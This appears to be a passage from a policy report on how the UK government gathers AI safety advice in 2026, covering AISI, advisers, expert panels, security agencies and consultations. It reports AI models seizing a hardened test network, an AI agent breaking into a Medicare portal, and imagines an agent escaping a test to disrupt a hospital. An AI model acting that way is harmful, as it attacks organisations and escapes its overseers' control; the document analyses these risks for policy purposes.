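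Henry de Zoete, who now runs AISI, has been both a special adviser and a civil servant. He was special adviser to the education secretary, Michael Gove, between 2010 and 2013, and later digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). He advised Sunak on AI in 2023 and 2024, but as a civil servant, and he was a civil servant again when he joined DSIT under a Labour government in March 2026. Special advisers and civil servants work under different rules, but we can't infer much about a person's opinions or friends from which kind of post they hold.

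### Chief scientific advisers and the rules on scientific advice

DSIT, the government's science department, had no chief scientific adviser of its own for well over a year after it was created. The first, Christopher Johnson, was due to start in July 2024, according to ITPro's *DSIT ramps up senior leadership hiring spree*. By then Sunak had held the Bletchley Park summit and DSIT had founded AISI.

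Johnson's background suited work on AI safety. He had worked in engineering and the physical sciences for more than 20 years with a focus on safety and security, held fellowships with NASA and the US Air Force, and helped to set up cyber-security laboratories for the civil nuclear industry. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to show that a system is safe enough to switch on, and AI developers now face a similar problem. It is hard to judge how much he drew on this experience when advising ministers on AI, because most of what a chief scientific adviser tells a department stays inside it.

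He worked with his counterparts in other departments under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Dame Angela McLean, who advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet. She also co-chairs the Council for Science and Technology, which advises them on strategic questions. People move between these bodies. Professor Sarah Sharples, for example, was chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport until six months before her appointment to the Council (*Professor Sarah Sharples appointed to the Council for Science and Technology*, 2026). The Council's members have included business executives as well as academics, and they must declare their personal, political and business interests.

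McLean's office, the Government Office for Science, has advised on AI safety at least once. Before the Bletchley Park summit, it published scenarios for how frontier AI might develop by 2030 and what could go wrong. Scenarios can help ministers prepare, but ministers still need AISI's tests to find out what a particular model can do now.

In an emergency, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of experts, also supply advice for COBR, the emergency meetings that the Prime Minister and Cabinet ministers attend. When DSIT advertised a fellowship on pandemic advice in 2026, it acknowledged that officials without a scientific background often have to interpret complicated science for these meetings. It wanted the fellow to prepare plain explanations before the next pandemic. A serious AI incident would presumably go through COBR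 too, and explanations prepared in advance would also be useful then, since few of those attending will know technical terms such as "jailbreak".

The government's principles on scientific advice, which date from 2010, allow for public disagreement between ministers and experts. They commit ministers to respecting independent advisers' academic freedom, and say that ministers should explain decisions that go against independent advice. Departments should publish that advice unless there is an overriding reason not to, such as national security. The principles cover outside experts and advisory committees, but not chief scientific advisers or other civil servants, who have their own professional codes. An academic who advises the government for five days a year therefore has a stronger claim to have that advice published than a full-time official who briefs the Prime Minister every week.

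It is unclear whether Johnson moved to BIST, which took over science, or whether anyone now does his job for AI policy in the Cabinet Office. McLean and the Council advise the Prime Minister and the whole Cabinet, so they still have ministers to advise without DSIT. Burnham also has access to Lord Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser who chairs the AI Taskforce. As Chief Scientific Adviser, Vallance provided "independent scientific advice", according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). He now helps carry out the government's AI strategy, and it is harder to give detached advice about a programme while being responsible for its success.

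### The College of Experts

On 18 June 2026 DSIT launched a College of Experts at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. DSIT meant the College to give officials quick access to independent specialists, and chose 71 members from nearly 1,200 applicants. LSE (2026) describes the work as anything from a short conversation to a workshop or a peer review. Johnson headed the College. DSIT did not pay the members but offered to cover their expenses.

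The College's 71 members could each give up to five days a year, or 355 days in total. That equals about 1.6 full-time posts, if a full-time official works 220 days a year. The members also covered quantum technology, the life sciences, cyber security and many other fields besides AI. If a fifth of them had been AI specialists, they would have supplied at most about 70 days a year, or a third of one post. By comparison, AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff.

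The number of days its members worked somewhat understates how useful the College could be. An hour with the right person may be enough to stop a policy team from making a basic mistake, and a department cannot employ a specialist in everything. The College could also have checked AISI's work from outside, which AISI's own staff cannot do. But five days a year is too little time to follow a field that moves as fast as AI, or to stay with a policy from first draft to final decision. Officials also still had to know which questions to ask the members.

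Of the members whose universities announced their appointments, Xiaowei Huang is the clearest example of an AI safety specialist. The University of Liverpool lists his expertise as verification (checking rigorously that a system will behave as it should), explainable AI (making a system's reasons understandable to people), and AI safety and security. His colleague Katie Atkinson works on explainable AI and its uses in law. Others study how AI affects society. They include Kate Devlin of King's College London (*Professor Kate Devlin appointed to DSIT College of Experts*, 2026) and Sander van der Linden, who told the University of Cambridge that he looked forward to advising Johnson on social media, online harms and AI. LSE's three members were Helen Margetts, Cosmina Dorobantu and Edgar Whitley. Most of these people would be more help on how AI affects the public than on whether a frontier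 model could escape its developer's control.

Burnham's government announced the end of DSIT on 21 July, 33 days after the launch and 15 days after LSE's announcement. It is unclear what became of the College, which can hardly have had time to advise on much. BIST would be the obvious new home, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) described it as a merger of DSIT with the business department. But the business department had been setting up its own College. The terms that the Department for Business and Trade (2026) published in May were much the same, with each member informally advising its chief scientific adviser for no more than five days a year. BIST may therefore have inherited two panels with the same name and purpose.

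Even if the College survived in BIST, its AI specialists could easily end up in the wrong department, because the Cabinet Office is now responsible for AI strategy. Officials there could still contact Huang directly, but the College was meant to spare them from having to know which expert to contact.

### The AI Council and the DSIT fellowships

In 2019 ministers set up the AI Council, an expert panel solely for AI, which advised them on regulation, skills, data ethics, defence and national security. Its members served fixed terms of up to three years. The Council last met on 21 June 2023 under its chair, Tabitha Goldstaub, and DSIT let it wind down as the terms ran out. Carter reported in *UK Gov Establishing "Wider Group of Expertise" In Lieu of AI Council* that DSIT would instead consult a broader group of experts on all its subjects, including AI, and would still draw on former Council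 members. DSIT had not yet named the group.

A month before the Council closed, Tony Blair, a former Labour Prime Minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published a report calling for its dissolution. They complained that the government's advisory channels had missed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and its use in those models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. The complaint about the transformer is unfair to the Council, since Google researchers published the design in 2017, two years before the Council existed. The complaint about language models is stronger, because the Council had been meeting for three years by the time ChatGPT came out in 2022, and anticipating such developments was a large part of its job.

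Blair and Hague wanted ministers to give priority to "meaningful input from leading global tech companies" instead. These companies are the first to know what their models can do, but they also have the most to gain from how ministers respond. The government took a better approach in 2023, when it hired its own technical staff in what became AISI and left general advice to the broader group. The College fitted the description of that group, but it came late for a field that moves as fast as AI, three years after DSIT had promised one.

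DSIT's fellowship scheme brought in outside specialists for longer. Fellows joined a policy team part-time for 12 months, and DSIT reimbursed their employers up to the equivalent civil service pay. The fourth group was due to start in autumn 2026, with 33 placements on offer. Eight were in AI, including one for a "Frontier AI Fellow". Fellows' hours varied, but one working two days a week would give about 88 days a year, as much as 17 or 18 College members combined. Thirty-three fellows working those hours would supply about eight times as many days as the whole College.

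Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth joined DSIT's Central AI Risk Function, a team in its AI policy directorate, and moved to AISI when DSIT reorganised. She worked on how to measure the harm AI might do, led projects with outside consultants on recording the risks of autonomous robots, and assessed foreign legislation. Her longer stay made this work possible. A College member could have reviewed any of it but could hardly have done it in five days.

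Applicants to the scheme had to be on an employer's payroll and have a direct link to one of nine partner bodies, such as the Royal Society or techUK. This excluded independent researchers and probably some of the younger people who do much of the work in AI safety, especially as DSIT was looking for professionals in mid-career or later. The scheme also placed company employees in policy teams. For example, Andy Harrison, from the defence technology company QinetiQ, worked on data protection policy. The team wanted his experience of putting AI to use, but an employee who will return to a company has a reason to consider how a policy would affect it.

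Applications closed on 6 May and DSIT planned to confirm the fellows over the summer, but Burnham abolished the department before the process finished. It is unclear whether the fourth group started, or which department the AI fellows would have joined.

### The Prime Minister's AI advisers

De Zoete, Matt Clifford and Jade Leung have each advised a Prime Minister on AI since 2023. The table omits Ian Hogarth, who has chaired AISI and its predecessor taskforce but has not held the adviser post.

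| Adviser | Prime Minister | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Henry de Zoete | Sunak | 2023 to 2024 |
| Matt Clifford | Starmer | 2025, until the end of July |
| Jade Leung | Starmer, then Burnham | August 2025 to September 2026 |
| Apparently vacant | Burnham | Since October 2026 |

Clifford left for personal reasons, and Starmer announced Leung as his replacement about two weeks later. According to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025), Leung was OpenAI's governance lead until 2023, when she left to become AISI's chief technology officer. She kept that job after her appointment as adviser. Under the terms in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she split her time between No 10 and AISI and reported to both Starmer and the technology secretary.

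This gave AISI a very direct route to the Prime Minister. It also meant that when Starmer wanted to know how seriously to take AISI's findings, he would ask someone who had helped to produce them. Leung's brief also went beyond safety. She was to help the country benefit from AI as well as prepare for its effects, and when she stepped down, Narayan thanked her for her work on AI Growth Zones (areas the government has picked for new data centres) and an AI deal with Ukraine, as well as for building AISI. In a single meeting with the Prime Minister, she would have had to choose which of these subjects to raise.

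Leung gave up both posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would become AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She therefore still advises the government on AI safety, but no longer as the Prime Minister's adviser.

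The Cabinet Office promised a successor "in due course". Burnham was still looking for one a month later, according to a Guardian report relayed by EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). He does not appear to have appointed anyone by 2 December, although *Machinery of Government changes* had said in July that a prime ministerial adviser on AI would support the AI Taskforce.

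The job may also be changing. The new adviser would prepare for AI's effect on employment, particularly for graduates starting in professional services, and advise on frontier AI and the use of AI in public services. Burnham was recruiting for No 10's policy unit, which had gaps after Starmer left. Many of that unit's staff are special advisers, so the next AI adviser could be a political appointee, unlike de Zoete when he advised Sunak. If so, the adviser would probably be closer to Burnham but less likely to stay on after he leaves.

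Narayan's post was vacant during the crisis of November 2026, but AISI warned Burnham directly by letter and he acted on it. In early December The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted a Politico journalist who called Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". Burnham had a full-time AI adviser when he took office in July, yet the Financial Times, which The Week also quotes, thought AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him then. His attention to the subject grew after she had left, when someone attacked the Department for Work and Pensions. This single case suggests that having an adviser does not by itself make a Prime Minister interested in AI, though her advice may have prepared him to take the letter seriously.

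The letter's senders also had links to Downing Street. De Zoete had helped establish AISI while working for Sunak, and in August 2026 he became its director, as reported in UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. He replaced Adam Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant who had most recently worked with DSIT, joined him as chief strategy officer. De Zoete had moved from No 10 to DSIT to AISI in three years, and Leung from AISI to No 10 and partly back. Such a small circle can work quickly because its members trust one another, but it may hear too little disagreement.

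### Conflicts of interest and unpublished advice

The main argument for personal advisers is that they know things the civil service does not. Someone who has worked at OpenAI can tell a Prime Minister how a frontier developer makes decisions and which of its promises it could easily keep. Career officials could learn this in time, but the models might have changed twice by then. Personal advisers can also be appointed quickly. Starmer replaced Clifford in about two weeks, whereas an applicant for the DSIT fellowship had to wait from May until the autumn to start. Josh Simons, a Labour MP and former minister, welcomed de Zoete's return to DSIT as "exactly what we need more of", despite de Zoete's history with the other party.

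But the speed depends on having a candidate ready. Burnham had not replaced Leung two months after she left. The post has also become vacant twice in 14 months for reasons to do with one person's private life, which would matter less if a team shared the knowledge.

The more serious objection is that people who know the AI industry well often have a stake in it. When de Zoete joined DSIT he described himself as an "angel investor in over a hundred start-ups", someone who puts his own money into young companies. His new job was to attract investment and help British technology companies grow, and Trendall understood that he would also help to inform AI policy. A policy that favours start-ups could therefore have made him richer. Nobody has produced evidence that he acted improperly, and a government that refused advice from anyone who had invested in technology would have few people to advise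 it on technology investment. But the public could not judge the risk without knowing which companies he had invested in and which decisions he kept out of.

PublicTechnology asked DSIT how many hours de Zoete would work, what he would earn, what grade he held, and whether the department had advertised the job or considered anyone else. DSIT replied only that the appointment complied with civil service recruitment rules. Those rules normally require fair and open competition, but they allow exceptions, including some short-term appointments, so a department can comply with them without advertising a job. Five months later de Zoete was running the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

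The usual safeguards are declaring interests and recusal, which means staying out of decisions that affect those interests. When DCMS set up its own College of Experts, it required members to withdraw from discussing any topic in which they had an interest, and it kept a register of their possible conflicts for its staff (DCMS, 2021). In the detailed list that DCMS published, one member declared past research funding from Shell and GSK for a cyber-security project, and another declared that her partner worked for British Fencing. It is hard to see why the public should know less about a Prime Minister's adviser than about unpaid academics who gave the department a few days a year.

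Recusal works better for panels than for personal advisers. If one of 71 experts has shares in a company, officials can ask another expert. If a Prime Minister's only AI adviser had to step out whenever OpenAI came up, the Prime Minister would have no advice on the hardest questions. An adviser with shares in the company would have to sell them before starting, or the Prime Minister would need a second person to advise on those decisions. Neither option helps if a former employee still sees the world roughly as the company does, as may happen. That outlook is not a financial interest, and there is no form for declaring it. The best remedy is probably for the Prime Minister to hear from people with different backgrounds as well, which is one reason the loss of the College would matter more than its 355 days suggest.

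There are good reasons to keep advice private, since advisers are more candid when they do not expect it to be published, and advice about a dangerous model could help an attacker. Some advisers have still spoken publicly while working for the government. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that in July 2026 Hogarth, while chairing AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Clifford, who had left government by then, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake". A special adviser who criticised the Prime Minister like this would probably have had to resign.

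But Hogarth was commenting on how Whitehall is organised, not disclosing what he had told ministers about AI. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter to Burnham about the growing risks became public because he asked AISI to publish it, as 10 Downing Street confirmed. He did so on the day he announced a new Cabinet committee and called for international guardrails, and the letter supported his case for both. A letter telling him his plans were too weak would have been more useful to Parliament, but he would have been free to withhold it.

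## What other departments and the security agencies contribute

AISI can tell a minister what a model did in a test, but has little first-hand knowledge of the harm the test simulates. Intelligence officers know how foreign states break into British networks, military scientists know how chemical weapons work, and the police know how fraudsters choose their victims. Most of these people never worked for DSIT, so Burnham's reorganisation did not move them. Their knowledge affects AI policy only if it reaches the department writing that policy.

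### How departments advise one another

Some advice comes from joint teams, in which officials from two organisations work on the same problem. These teams are most useful before anyone has settled on a policy. Two bodies can also share an assessment, by agreeing on one account of the evidence or at least publishing their conclusions together. That spares ministers from choosing between rival experts, but it can hide a disagreement they ought to know about.

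The last stage before an announcement is clearance. Ministers have to defend the government's policies in public even if they argued against them in private, so a minister with a new policy first needs the agreement of every colleague whose department it affects. The minister usually seeks this through a "write-round", a letter to the members of the relevant Cabinet committee. The members' officials look for problems, and each member agrees, agrees on conditions or objects. If they cannot settle the matter by letter, the committee can meet. The Treasury has to accept any new spending.

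If Narayan wanted to make developers report dangerous behaviour by their models, the business secretary might object that companies would invest elsewhere. The home secretary might want the reports to go to the police as well. The foreign secretary, who is responsible for GCHQ, might insist that some of them stay secret. Each could be right, and the policy would probably improve as a result. But clearance comes late, and it gives every affected minister a chance to weaken the proposal. AISI has no vote, so it must rely on the Cabinet Office's ministers to defend the technical content. The letters stay private, so outsiders cannot tell which department weakened a policy.

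One department normally leads on a policy. It drafts the policy, usually pays for most of it, and answers to Parliament if it fails. Contributing departments supply evidence and comment on drafts, but their officials can then return to their own work. A contributor may therefore know the most about a danger but have little say in how much the government spends on it.

### What each body knows

The NCSC is part of GCHQ and deals with real attacks, whereas AISI mostly studies simulated ones. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, said that the NCSC had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, over twice as many as the year before. NCSC staff know which weaknesses attackers use and how quickly a competent security team notices an attack.

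For a test it published on 1 December 2026, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC helped to review the network's security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

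AISI could establish all this by itself, but it has much more difficulty saying how Zero Energy compares with the networks of ordinary British companies. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, could help with that. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the test network may have been more secure than many real ones. He also warned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, since the models had not faced a capable security team. His advice to organisations included taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them.

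The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to Onwurah that AISI worked closely with Dstl to assess the "dual-use" scientific abilities of advanced AI, those that could serve peaceful research or a weapons programme. Dstl's scientists work on defences against chemical and biological weapons, so they can judge whether a model's instructions would produce a weapon and at which step a beginner would fail. AISI's graders can mark the same instructions as feasible but cannot try them. Very little about this joint work is public, so it is hard to tell how far AISI depends on it.

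The Home Office contributes knowledge of crime. In the same letter, Kyle announced a criminal misuse team inside AISI that would do research directly with the Home Office. He named fraud and child sexual abuse among the crimes that AI could make easier. AISI can test whether a model helps people imitate someone's voice, but the Home Office and the police are better placed to know whether criminals are doing this and how much money victims lose. The Home Office also drafts much of the criminal law, so a joint team can give its findings straight to the officials who might propose a new offence.

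Kyle also listed the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) among AISI's partners. LASR brings together government, universities and companies to study AI and national security, including how an attacker might corrupt, manipulate or steal an AI system. AISI mostly studies what a model could do to other people, but its work overlaps with LASR's because it also tests safeguards. UA.News' *Britain to strengthen cyber defences and urge AI companies to improve safety*, citing the Guardian, reports Geoffrey Irving's concern that hostile states could steal unreleased advanced models. He did not think the companies' protections could stop them. If he is right, the government would have to plan for attackers who have the model itself and can remove its safeguards.

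Sector regulators know what happens when businesses start to use AI. A financial regulator can ask how many banks rely on the same AI supplier, and a health regulator can collect reports of harm to patients, neither of which AISI can learn from its tests. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also have regulators oversee more of the computing that AI needs. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee data centres, and the Information Commissioner's Office would oversee companies that manage other firms' IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience* (2026). The digital regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which consulted on AI agents in 2025, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

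The table shows where each contributor stands now that DSIT is gone.

| Contributor | Where it belongs | After DSIT's abolition |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | GCHQ | Still working with AISI in December 2026 |
| Dstl | Ministry of Defence | Dstl did not move, but it is unclear whether the joint work continues |
| Criminal misuse team | AISI, working with the Home Office | Unclear |
| LASR | A partnership of several bodies | Unclear |
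| Sector regulators | Mostly independent of ministers | Kept their powers, though some had a new sponsor department to find |

### Secret and published advice

In early October 2026, the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ briefed the Cabinet on the threats AI poses to national security, according to a Sunday Times report relayed by UA.News. What they said is not public. Advice of this kind can draw on intercepted messages, human sources and unpatched software flaws. This may be the government's best evidence, but publishing it could endanger a source or help an attacker.

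Few people can check the agencies' secret advice for mistakes. Academics cannot repeat the analysis, and companies cannot point out that the agencies have misunderstood their products. Even inside government, an official without the right security clearance may have to write policy from a summary. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see some secret material, but most MPs cannot, so a minister who relies on the agencies' advice in a debate is asking them to take it on trust.

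Outsiders can do much more with published advice. AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models an easier start on Zero Energy than intended. AISI had also switched off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and there were no human defenders. A sceptical reader can discount the result accordingly. If AISI had put these findings in a secret paper, the minister would have learned of the router only if an official thought it worth mentioning.

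Published advice often leaves out the most persuasive evidence. After AI agents attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, issued a statement calling for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected, and warning against relying on "detection alone after the fact". This is sensible, but so general that a company could agree with it without changing anything. In November the NCSC went further and warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)). The agency probably has secret evidence relevant to this forecast, but a water company deciding whether to replace its old equipment cannot see it and has to decide how much to trust the NCSC.

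The government sometimes publishes a conclusion but withholds the details. In an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, Kendall reported AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had previously assessed. She combined this with practical advice, much of it from the NCSC, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. That is probably the most useful form for a company, which needs to know what to do but not how an attack works.

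### The programme of 12 October 2026

On 12 October Narayan announced that the government would use frontier AI to find flaws in its own systems and would plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and DCMS issued the joint press release. The division of work below is based on that release, Narayan's written statement in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), and the account of his speech in Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026).

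| Task | Minister | Bodies involved |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws in government systems | Narayan, Baroness Lloyd (cyber minister, DCMS) and Dan Jarvis (Security Minister, Home Office) jointly | Government Cyber Unit and individual departments |
| Planning for incidents with AI agents | Narayan announced it but did not name a lead minister | Cabinet Office, NCSC, DCMS and AISI |
| Wider defence against cyber attacks | Jarvis | Several departments |
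| Testing the latest models | Narayan | AISI |

The programme to find flaws grew out of two pilots. In one, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) worked with the NCSC and AISI on a series of hackathons, short events at which teams used frontier models to search for weaknesses in code. GC3's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the centre as a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT. DSIT's half presumably passed to DCMS. In the other pilot, described in AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's engineers spent two weeks searching their own cloud platform for errors. The partners needed one another because AISI understands the models, the NCSC understands attackers, and the departments run the systems and have to repair them.

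Narayan told Parliament that the pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories (stores of software code) in 18 departments, or about two and a half per repository. This shows that the models can find problems for programmers to work on, but not how serious the flaws were, how many the models missed, or how many a conventional scanner would have caught more cheaply. The press release calls them "potential" vulnerabilities, so some may never have been usable in an attack.

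Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that the hackathons examined public government code. This is a reasonable place to start, since attackers can read it too, but a department's most fragile system may be an old one whose code has never been public. Having an independent team attack the same systems before and after the repairs would test the programme better.

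Narayan also said in the announcement that the time taken to fix known weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to eight. As Infosecurity Magazine quotes him, he credited the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service, not the AI pilots. He said the service had "helped", so other changes may have contributed. The figure covers only weaknesses that someone has already identified, so a department could fix those in eight days and still have a serious flaw that has gone unnoticed for years.

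Eight days is much faster than 50, but in December Peter Haigh advised finding and fixing vulnerabilities within hours. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in less than a day. Breaking into a test network differs from exploiting a newly discovered flaw in a government department, so we cannot compare the times directly, but they suggest that a repair target designed for human attackers may be too slow for AI ones.

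The incident plans are at a much earlier stage. In October ministers were still working out how to contain a rogue agent and help those it had harmed. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, complained that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She is right that these are missing, although departments can plan a joint emergency response without a new law. Detecting an emergency is the harder problem. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. A similar delay in Britain could mean that the government starts using even an excellent plan far too late.

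Jarvis's part of the work depends on the National Cyber Action Plan, a strategy for defending the whole economy, which is separate from the January 2026 Government Cyber Action Plan for the public sector. Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reports that the government first meant to publish the national plan by the end of 2025, then postponed it in July, when Starmer resigned, and again in November. Unnamed sources told him that the new date was 9 December. On 3 December the Cabinet Office announced, in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), that Jarvis would launch the plan the following week. The announcement previewed a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, but did not explain how departments would divide responsibility for attacks by AI agents.

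### The case for and against spreading responsibility

The case for this arrangement is that expertise should sit with the bodies that deal with each harm. A minister defending it in the Lords said existing regulators could tailor their oversight to each sector's risks instead of applying "a one-size-fits-all model", according to Westminster Brief. The same argument applies to the security agencies. If AISI hired its own fraud investigators, weapons scientists and incident responders, it would take years to match what other bodies already know, and it would probably do less testing in the meantime. Zero Energy was a better test, with better advice, because AISI could call on the NCSC.

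The main objection is that no body is clearly responsible for some risks. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California, rented computing power from a British company and disrupted a hospital, AISI could study the agent's behaviour, the NCSC could trace the intrusion, and health officials could move patients. A regulator could ask whether the hospital had protected itself properly. But none of these bodies regulates the developer that lost control of the agent. In a committee hearing published by UK Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti told Narayan that several witnesses wanted risks managed during the design and development of AI. Most sector regulators have nothing to inspect at that stage.

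Duplication is a smaller but real worry. The programme to find flaws in government systems will run alongside the October Budget's new vulnerability centre and Cyber Shield. The three may complement each other because they cover different systems, but all need people who understand both AI and cyber security. The new National Agentic Security Unit and AISI will want the same people. AISI's extra £120 million is spread over four years, according to Martin, or £30 million a year.

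Committee evidence gives the critics some support. Martin reports that in November 2026 the Lords National Resilience Committee found Britain dangerously underprepared for crises that spread from one sector to another, and said the government "appears complacent". The government had already admitted in January that it would miss its 2030 target for making all its organisations resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods, according to techUK's *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen public sector cyber security*. Its remedy then was partly to centralise. DSIT's *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services* gave a new Government Cyber Unit the job of coordinating work on risks that "no single organisation can solve alone", but Burnham abolished DSIT six months later.

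This evidence is about resilience and cyber security in general, and does not prove that dividing the work caused the failures. Old equipment and a change of Prime Minister would have caused trouble under any arrangement. But divided responsibility is most likely to cause delays in a crisis that crosses sectors, and incidents involving AI agents could develop faster than most. The expertise can stay where it is, provided ministers decide before the next incident which of them is in charge.

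## Evidence from outside government: consultations, scientific reports and Parliament

Most people who study AI safety have no government post. A few, such as the members of DSIT's College of Experts, got an official role. The rest can respond to government calls for evidence, contribute to scientific assessments that governments commission, or try to persuade Parliament or the public.

| Route | Who sets the question | Who may answer | Must the government reply? |
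|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation or call for information | The department | Usually anyone, though officials may aim a request at certain groups | It normally publishes one response to a consultation, but may publish nothing after a call for information |
| Commissioned scientific assessment | The governments that commission it, then its chair and writers | Experts whom governments or the organisers choose | No |
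| Parliamentary inquiry | A committee of MPs, peers or both | Anyone in writing, but the committee chooses who speaks | Yes, by convention, to the committee's report |

Experts can also write an open letter or talk to journalists. They then choose the question themselves, but ministers are free to ignore them.

### The white paper consultation of 2023

DSIT published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023. The paper proposed that existing regulators apply five principles to AI in their own sectors, the first being "safety, security and robustness". A new central team would coordinate the regulators and look for risks that none of them covered.

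DSIT then consulted the public for 12 weeks. It asked 33 questions, 12 with set answers and 21 open-ended. It had received 409 written responses by the closing date of 21 June, according to the government's reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (DSIT, 2024). Officials discarded 50 as duplicates, blanks or spam, which left 359.

| Type of respondent | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
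| Industry, trade associations and trade unions | 132 | 37% |
| Individuals | 63 | 18% |
| Universities, research organisations and think tanks | 39 | 11% |
| Small and medium-sized businesses | 37 | 10% |
| Charities and campaign groups | 28 | 8% |
| Regulators | 23 | 6% |
| Legal and professional advisers | 13 | 4% |
| Other | 24 | 7% |

Officials also spoke to 364 people, 278 of them at 19 roundtables. They designed some roundtables for people they heard from less often. One, for example, dealt with AI's effect on marginalised communities, and Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, chaired another for ordinary citizens.

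Officials read each written answer and sorted it by theme. They reported the results mostly in words, with "some" meaning between a tenth and a fifth of respondents and "many" meaning a large number but less than half. Readers can tell from these words roughly how common an opinion was, but not whether it came from Google or from a charity.

One question was how to decide which models need special rules. A simple method is to measure the computing power used to train a model, because more computing power usually makes a model more capable. Half of those who answered thought this was a poor guide, and some wanted the government to look at a model's capabilities and uses instead. Respondents also thought audits and evaluations would work, and some wanted them to be compulsory. A few supported bans, limits or a moratorium.

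The government had planned to reply in the autumn of 2023, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government’s response to 2023 White Paper on AI regulation* (2024). It replied on 6 February 2024, more than seven months after the consultation closed. It kept the five principles and its reliance on existing regulators, and declined to legislate until it was "confident that it is the right thing to do".

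The biggest change was that DSIT now argued that existing law probably did not adequately cover the companies building the most capable models, and made a case for binding requirements on a small number of developers. It accepted that computing power was an imperfect measure of a model's capabilities but kept it, because some controls might have to apply before anyone knew what a model could do. Its early idea was to forecast capabilities from both computing power and test scores.

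DSIT made smaller changes too. Respondents strongly supported a regulatory "sandbox", in which companies try out products under supervision, and most favoured versions that involved several regulators. DSIT instead funded a pilot advice service run jointly by four regulators, saying the consultation had shown that companies most needed help with rules from more than one regulator. It also announced £10 million to improve regulators' technical skills, after regulators said at the roundtables that their knowledge of AI varied.

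In *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells found "very little movement" from the original proposals. That is fair about the framework as a whole, and even more so about public procurement, his main interest. It understates the new argument for binding requirements, although a government can argue for them much more easily than it can introduce a bill, and the promised law on frontier AI had still not appeared by December 2026.

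It is hard to say how much of the change came from the consultation. Between June 2023 and February 2024, the government also hosted the Bletchley Park summit, founded AISI and received a critical report from a Commons committee. DSIT wrote that it was responding to "repeated calls" for action on these models, which could have come from any of these sources. The consultation's influence is clearest in the advice service, because DSIT explained how the responses had affected its design. The consultation ended long before Burnham abolished DSIT, and any department can still hold another.

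### The 2026 call for information on secure AI infrastructure

On 29 January 2026 the government issued a call for information on how to protect the computing systems that run advanced AI. A call for information gathers facts before officials have a proposal, whereas a consultation usually tests one. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists possible attacks. Someone might steal a model's weights (the trained parameters that hold its abilities), obtain sensitive data, or change how the system behaves. An AI agent might also compromise the systems it runs on.

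Officials wanted AI and cyber-security companies, the rest of industry and academics to tell them what protections existed, what made better ones impractical, and which ideas deserved research or a technical trial. Engineers who run data centres can answer such questions far better than the general public, but their employers would have to pay for any new protection and so have a reason to call expensive measures impractical. Academics with no stake in the cost could check such claims if they knew enough about how the data centres work.

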